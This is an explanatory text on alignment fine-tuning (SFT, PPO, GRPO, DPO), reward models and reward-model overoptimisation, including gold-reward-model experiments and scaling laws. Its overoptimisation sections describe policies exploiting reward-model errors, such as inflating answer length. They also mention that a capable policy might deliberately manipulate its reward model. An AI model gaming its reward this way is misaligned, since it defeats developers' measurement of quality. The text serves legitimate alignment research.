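# Comparing alignment fine-tuning algorithms with a shared reward model

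## The four training methods and the reward model

In alignment fine-tuning, developers adjust a pretrained language model so that its responses fit what people want. Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. For example, when asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned one answers "Paris" (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Four widely used fine-tuning methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), proximal policy optimisation (PPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

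To find out which of the four methods works best, a researcher can train a copy of the same starting model with each method and give all four copies the same prompts. A reward model then gives each response a single number meant to predict which responses people prefer. Whether the method with the highest average score is the best one depends on how each method works, and in particular on what part a reward model played in its training.

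Such comparisons test the methods separately, but developers mostly use them in sequence when training production models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes running SFT, fitting a reward model and then running PPO against it. Human labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert summarises, uses SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs of responses, then reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts.

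Some notation helps. Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response. A language model produces $y$ one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Regarded in this way, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is a *policy*.

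### Fitting a reward model to preferences

A reward model usually begins as a copy of the SFT model. The developer adds a linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number, $r(x,y)$, and trains the model on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that a labeller preferred and a response $y_l$ that the labeller rejected.

The Bradley–Terry model connects the numbers to the choices. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and predicts that a judge will pick item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Setting $p=e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

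$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score difference of 1 therefore means a predicted preference of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 0 means 50%, 2 means about 88%, and 3 means about 95%.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

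If the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient update raises its score relative to the rejected response's. Lambert notes that developers commonly make a single pass over the preference data because further passes overfit.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* by assuming that each response has a fixed worth, that the labeller perceives this worth plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution, and that the labeller picks the response with the higher perceived worth. Because each response has a single worth, the model can't represent cyclic preferences. If it predicts that most people prefer A to B and B to C, it must also predict that most prefer A to C, even if real labellers don't.

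The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not affect it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the objective described below. A score of 4.2 on its own therefore carries no information about quality, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt need not be better than one that scores 2 on another. This is a good reason to have every policy answer the same prompts, because each prompt's arbitrary offset then enters all the policies' averages equally and cancels when one average is subtracted from another.

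### The objective: reward minus a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning from a reward model usually aims at this quantity:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen model, usually the SFT model, from which further training starts. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained policy has moved from it. A divergence of 0.69 nats means the trained policy gives its own responses twice the probability that the reference policy gives them, on a geometric average. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty for this divergence. At $\beta=0.1$, ten nats of divergence cancel one point of reward.

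According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is there to keep the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety, because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A weak penalty makes overoptimisation more likely, in which further training raises the score but lowers true quality.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) presents PPO, DPO and GRPO as three ways of solving this problem. SFT is not one of them because its loss contains no reward. Lambert reports that many training runs aimed at reasoning omit the penalty entirely. A PPO or GRPO run with $\beta=0$ has a different objective from a DPO run, which requires a nonzero $\beta$.

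All four methods share a form of update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes each method's gradient as an average of $\nabla\log\pi(\text{token})$ multiplied by a coefficient. A positive coefficient makes a token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The methods differ in where the responses come from and how the coefficient is set.

| Method | Input to training | Origin of the responses | What sets the coefficient |
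|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with model answers | People or a stronger model | Always 1 |
| PPO | Prompts and a reward model | The current policy | Reward compared with a learned prediction |
| GRPO | Prompts and a reward model | The current policy, several per prompt | Reward compared with the rest of the group |
| DPO | Preference pairs | A dataset collected beforehand | Positive for the preferred response, negative for the rejected one |

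Training on responses that the current policy has just produced is *on-policy*, and training on responses collected beforehand is *offline*.

### SFT: imitation of demonstrations

SFT takes prompts paired with demonstrations, which are good answers written by people or by a stronger model. Its loss is the one used in pretraining, restricted to the response:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

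The developer masks the prompt tokens so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. Zeng and colleagues point out that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the policy's. This divergence is large when the policy gives little probability to answers the demonstrators were likely to write, so the trained policy tends to spread its probability over everything they wrote, including weaker answers. The loss weights every demonstrated token equally, and the data contain no examples of what to avoid.

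Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces a policy that imitates its training demonstrations. In most pipelines, this policy is also the starting model and the reference policy for PPO, GRPO and DPO. The SFT model in a comparison is therefore often the one the other methods started from, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is zero.

### PPO: clipped updates with a learned value function

PPO takes a set of prompts, a reward model and the SFT policy, and then repeats a loop:

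1. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response. The score usually arrives at the last token only, and the developer subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at every token as the drift penalty.
3. A second network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ is, in its simplest form, the reward that did follow minus this prediction.
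4. The optimiser takes one or more gradient steps on the batch, and the loop starts again with the updated policy.

The gradient steps maximise a clipped objective, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced:

$$\mathbb E_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

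The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the policy under training with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the batch. If $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token had a probability of 10% under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the objective gives no further gain for raising that probability above 12% when the advantage is positive, or for lowering it below 8% when the advantage is negative. The minimum in the formula leaves moves in the wrong direction unclipped, so the optimiser can still correct them.

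Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot-control tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. These results strongly support clipping in that setting, but the policies were small networks that started from random behaviour, which makes them very different from a pretrained language model.

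The clip limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves from the reference policy over the whole run. With the clip alone, a hundred small steps can still add up to a large divergence from the reference policy.

The value function is PPO's main source of overhead. It is typically a separate model about the size of the policy, it needs its own squared-error loss, and it must learn to use unfinished text to predict a score that is given only at the end.

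### GRPO: rewards standardised within a group

GRPO removes the value function. For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ responses, the reward model scores them all, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward measured against its own group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a group of four responses has rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3, so the deviations are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Their squares sum to 14, which gives a variance of 14/4 = 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.87. The advantages are therefore about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The policy becomes less likely to produce the first two responses and more likely to produce the fourth, while the third contributes nothing on account of its reward. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the variance gives −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39. The proportions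 are the same and the steps slightly smaller.)

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, and the rest of the objective follows PPO, except that the drift penalty sits in the loss and not in the reward:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}\Big\}.$$

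The term $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{i,t}$ uses a single sampled token to estimate the divergence as $u-\log u-1$, which is never negative. Here $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that token.

*DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 mathematics questions, groups of 64, $\beta=0.04$ and a trained reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set. The run made a single update per batch, so $\rho$ stayed at 1 and the clip had no effect.

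Standardising has side effects that affect comparisons. Rewards of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6, so a group of near-identical responses can produce as large an update as a group with real differences, even if the small differences are noise in the reward model. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division by the standard deviation because dividing gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. The factor $1/|y_i|$ also introduces a bias, because each token in a 100-token response weighs ten times as much as a token in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage.

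The meaning of $\beta$ changes too. In the worked group, one unit of advantage equals 1.87 points of reward, so a $\beta$ of 0.04 is roughly equivalent to 0.075 with raw rewards. Using the same $\beta$ in PPO and GRPO therefore does not produce the same trade-off between reward and drift.

Published comparisons often include two simpler, related methods. REINFORCE (1992) multiplies the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability by the response's reward, usually minus a baseline, and uses no value function or clipping. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses per prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become advantages of −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4. *Back to Basics* (2024) recommends both methods, arguing that PPO's extra components are unnecessary when training starts from a capable pretrained model.

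### DPO: a classification loss on preference pairs

DPO takes the same preference pairs that would otherwise train a reward model and trains the policy on them directly. Rafailov and colleagues reach its loss from the shared objective in a few lines. For a fixed prompt and reward function, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

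Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The term with $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy reweighted by reward. At $\beta=0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

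Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy. With $\ell_\pi(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the result is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood, as for a reward model, yields the DPO loss:

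$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)-\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an implicit reward. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. With $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratio of the preferred response $y_w$ must exceed that of the rejected response $y_l$ by ten nats for the policy to imply a 73% preference. The gradient raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with the largest weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

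The derivation shows that DPO and reward-model training followed by reinforcement learning have the same optimum under ideal conditions, but this does not guarantee that two real runs on the same preference data end at the same policy. PPO uses a reward model to score the current policy's responses, whereas the DPO loss constrains the policy only on the pairs in the dataset. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair, so it can decrease while both become less likely, provided the rejected response's likelihood falls further. Lambert calls this preference displacement and mentions a hypothesis that the lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset. The practical effect of this displacement is not well known.

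The origin of the pairs therefore matters a lot. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference policy and having people label them, but they expect most users to take an existing public dataset. In many current datasets, a strong language model labels the pairs. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 decided in advance which model's responses would be preferred, taking the preferred responses from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and the rejected ones from its 0.6-billion-parameter version.

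Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant that recurs in the literature, optimises pairwise preferences directly, without assuming an underlying reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) credits it to Azar and colleagues.

### When each method uses a reward model

PPO and GRPO query a reward model throughout training. With the settings in *DeepSeekMath*, one pass over 144,000 questions at 64 responses each requires about 9.2 million scores. Each score shifts the policy towards responses that this particular reward model rates highly. GRPO can do without a reward model if a program that checks answers supplies the reward, as often happens in mathematics and coding, but open-ended requests have no such program. Best-of-$n$ sampling, a common baseline that involves no training, uses a reward model at answering time to pick the highest-scoring of $n$ responses drawn from a policy.

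SFT and standard DPO do not use a reward model during training. Standard DPO needs only the policy, a reference policy and a fixed set of preference pairs, although a reward model may have labelled those pairs beforehand. Online versions of DPO generate and label new responses during training. In the simplest comparison, the same reward model is used for training and for the final scores, so only the PPO and GRPO policies have been trained directly on the score used to rank them.

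## How optimising against a reward model goes wrong

A reward model is a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for the quality people want, because developers fit it to a limited set of comparisons. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies to reward models because training pushes a policy towards high-scoring responses, including some that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of quality after training than before it.

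Reward models overrate responses for two main reasons. Their scores contain random error, so some responses score too high by chance. The models also make systematic mistakes on responses unlike their training data. Random error makes the real improvement smaller than the measured one, while systematic mistakes can make a policy worse than it was before optimisation.

### Selection on noise

Let $X$ be a response's true quality and $Z$ a random error, so that the proxy score is $X+Z$. Anyone who selects responses for a high $X+Z$ selects partly for quality and partly for luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the division. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a response with proxy score $s$ is

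$$\mathbb E[X\mid X+Z=s]=\mathbb E[X]+\big(s-\mathbb E[X]-\mathbb E[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction is the slope of a regression of $X$ on $X+Z$, so the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by it. If quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is two thirds, and a proxy gain of 1.5 yields an expected true gain of 1.0.

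Noise of this kind can't make quality fall. The fraction is positive and the same at every score, so each extra point of proxy gain brings the same true gain. In best-of-$n$ sampling with the same variances, raising $n$ from 100 to 10,000 increases the selected response's expected proxy gain from 3.07 to 4.72 and its expected true gain from 2.05 to 3.14. The gap between the two grows from 1.02 to 1.57, but the responses still improve.

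How optimisation goes wrong depends on the distribution of the reward model's error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed error, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. They prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and no gain in quality. Suppose one response in a million has an error of 1,000 points or more. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand gains at least a point of average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.006 nats, so a KL penalty does little to discourage it.

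When error is light-tailed, responses with huge errors are so rare under the reference policy that a policy must diverge far from it to favour them. If the error is also independent of quality, true quality can grow without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The catastrophe that heavy-tailed error can cause therefore looks unlikely for this reward model. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and errors that depend on the kind of response are a more plausible cause of a decline.

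### Exploitation of unfamiliar responses

Suppose, for example, that longer answers are always better in the preference data, but none exceeds 300 words. A reward model trained on these data can learn to score longer answers higher at any length, because no comparison contradicts that pattern. PPO then pushes the policy towards 2,000-word answers, where the pattern no longer holds. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

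The reward model scores the policy's responses less accurately as training continues. At first, the responses resemble those in the preference data, and the scores are fairly accurate. As the policy changes, more of its responses are unlike those in the data. For these responses, the correlation between score and quality weakens and can become negative.

Length can also be a misleading sign of quality, even on familiar text. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer adds length without adding information. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of error to behave much like noise, wasting optimisation without reducing quality. They noted that a policy might also deliberately manipulate the reward model. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not extend to models that can.

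### The gold reward model experiment

To observe a decline, a researcher has to know the true quality of a policy's responses at many points in training, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a *gold reward model*, a large reward model whose scores count as the truth within the experiment. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and proceeded as follows:

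1. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the response with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which 10% served as a validation set.
2. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining comparisons.
3. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty in one set of runs and best-of-$n$ sampling in another.
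4. They scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold reward model.

Reward models have arbitrary offsets, so the researchers shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also set the variance of the gold scores to one and rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's preference probabilities. The *proxy–gold gap* is the amount by which a policy's proxy score exceeds its gold score on this common scale.

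As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n=10$, the proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With $n=100$, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

At $n=30{,}000$, the proxy selected an answer about potholes, and the gold reward model gave it 0.55, higher than its score for the sponge answer. So the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a policy departs from the gold model's scores, not from human judgement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

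### The fitted laws and their peaks

Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ for the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

with the left-hand law for reinforcement learning and the right-hand one for best-of-$n$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values in the two laws and vary with the reward model. This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient of the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ the strength of the later decline. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to unfamiliar responses. They attribute to noise the difference between $\alpha$ and the steeper slope of the proxy score.

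To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd}=\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta d^*.$$

With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the peak is at $d^*=e^{1.5}\approx4.48$, or about 20 nats, and the gain there is about 1.79. The same constants give these values along the curve:

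| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold gain | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.11 | 0.0 |

The curve is flat near the top. A run that stops at half or twice the best divergence keeps more than 90% of the possible gain, but at 148 nats the policy is no better than it was at the start.

The peak's location is very sensitive to the constants because $\alpha/\beta$ appears in an exponent. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain at the peak to 3.09. Constants from someone else's experiment are therefore a poor guide to when to stop a run.

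For best-of-$n$, the derivative is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d^*=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d^*=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, and the gain is 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so 6.25 nats corresponds to an $n$ of about 1,400. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so a good stopping point for one method can't be used to choose a stopping point for the other.

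The best-of-$n$ law has stronger support than the law for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), then confirmed it in a new experiment up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning law can't be right near the start of training, since its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried a version without this defect, but it extrapolated worse.

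Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ in the reinforcement learning law hardly changed with proxy size. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. One pass over four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but four passes over the same data did not improve it. Optimisation improved a 6-billion-parameter policy less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

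A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but, surprisingly, did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect was much like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

Another remedy is to collect new preferences during training and refit the reward model to the policy's latest responses. If the constants stay the same and the $k$ rounds cover equal distances, the reinforcement learning law implies an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. The second round raises $\log k$ by 0.69, but the fourth raises it by only 0.29.

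In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with PPO. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters and a 410-million-parameter policy, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth. Most variants gained little after the third. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of combining them. These results agree with the predicted diminishing returns, though Wolf and colleagues did not set out to test the formula.

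### Overoptimisation in DPO and related methods

Because standard DPO queries no reward model, one might expect it to escape the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does not. They compared DPO with IPO and with SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), another method that trains directly on preference pairs. Let $z$ be the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response. The losses are then

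$$\text{DPO: }-\log\sigma(z),\qquad \text{IPO: }(z-1)^2,\qquad \text{SLiC: }\max(0,\,1-z).$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, so there is always some incentive to widen the difference, whereas IPO's loss rises again once $z$ exceeds 1.

The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used seven values of the KL coefficient for each method, which makes 63 combinations of model size, method and coefficient. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset.

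The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for all three methods. Many runs with a weak KL constraint peaked after a quarter of an epoch and got worse for the rest of it. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference policy and declined almost at once. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and its 6.9-billion-parameter version showed little or no decline.

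With only 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small dip in a single run is weak evidence. The pattern is more convincing because it appears across methods and model sizes. The researchers also saw it for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences.

The law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ law, fitted about as well. So the data support a curve that rises and then falls with $d$, but they aren't enough to tell which formula is right.

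For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking preference pairs was closely related to the win rate, so these statistics were little help in predicting its decline. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not prevent the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and C never appears in the data. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that produces A and B 50% of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that produces each 1% of the time and C 98% of the time. Real preference datasets contain a tiny fraction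 of all possible responses, which leaves a lot of room for probability to move to text that nobody has compared.

They tested this on a small artificial task in which a policy chooses one of three actions at each step. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three demonstrations and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the sequences in the pair often became less likely. A single pair is an extreme case, and the DPO results varied a lot between repeats. The experiment therefore shows that the losses allow such a shift, but not how large it is in a language model.

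A drop in the probability of preferred responses is not a bad sign in itself. In the summarisation runs, the win rate at first improved as these responses became less likely, and it fell only after their probability had dropped below a certain point.

A DPO policy can be overoptimised even if it was trained without a reward model. In a comparison of fine-tuning methods, if a researcher trains for a full epoch by default and tests only the final checkpoint, DPO may look worse than it would have a quarter of the way through.

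### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Imagine a large collection of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, the expected gain over a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards satisfies

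$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by $\delta$ produces a KL divergence of $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats, so a maximum divergence of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt, and the comparisons carry no information about other responses. One can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows with $\sqrt{\log(2pM)}$. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of the bound, so the bound can't be much lower in general.

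Because the bound grows this slowly, raising it takes much more data. With $\sigma=1$, $p=0.01$ and $K$ large enough not to matter, the bound is 2.26 with 600 comparisons, 4.17 with 300,000 and 4.69 with 3 million. The last tenfold increase in data raises the bound by about 12%.

Aouad and colleagues also use the law to suggest how far to optimise. They recommend increasing the KL budget in line with $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget leaves possible gains unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. The fraction $p$ is an idealisation that researchers cannot measure from a real dataset, so they can use the rule to decide how fast the budget should grow, but they still have to find its starting value by experiment.

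Their own experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from the Llama-3.3-Nemotron family. The proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, a fixed policy generated 8,192 responses. The researchers recorded the highest average gold gain from best-of-$n$ sampling at any $n$ up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats).

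For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, one in $\sqrt M$ 80.3% and one in $M$ 57.1%. The researchers also added realistic noise to the labels, which changed about a third of them, and trained the two smaller proxies on the result. A line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ then explained 95% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 96% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The results clearly rule out fast growth. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is much weaker, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

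The bound describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, each response's proxy score equals its expected true reward given the data, so divergence beyond the useful amount brings no further gain but does no harm. Real proxies make systematic errors, which cause true reward to fall after the peak.

Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-$n$ and a method that reweights the same sampled responses to imitate KL-regularised training. They trained no policies and used no human labels. A limit of 8 nats for best-of-$n$ is therefore weak evidence about where a PPO or GRPO run should stop.

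### Measurements with newer reward models and GRPO

Some recent reward models write a verdict instead of giving a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such models as judges in online DPO for creative writing, where the judge picks the better of two stories written by the current policy. For their gold model, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

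In one run, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained a policy of the same size. The policy's Elo rating under the gold model peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold model would rate a story from the policy at its peak higher than one from step 460 in about 85% of comparisons.

More accurate judges did not reliably train better policies. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set is evidently a poor predictor of how well a judge will hold up once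 a policy is optimising against it.

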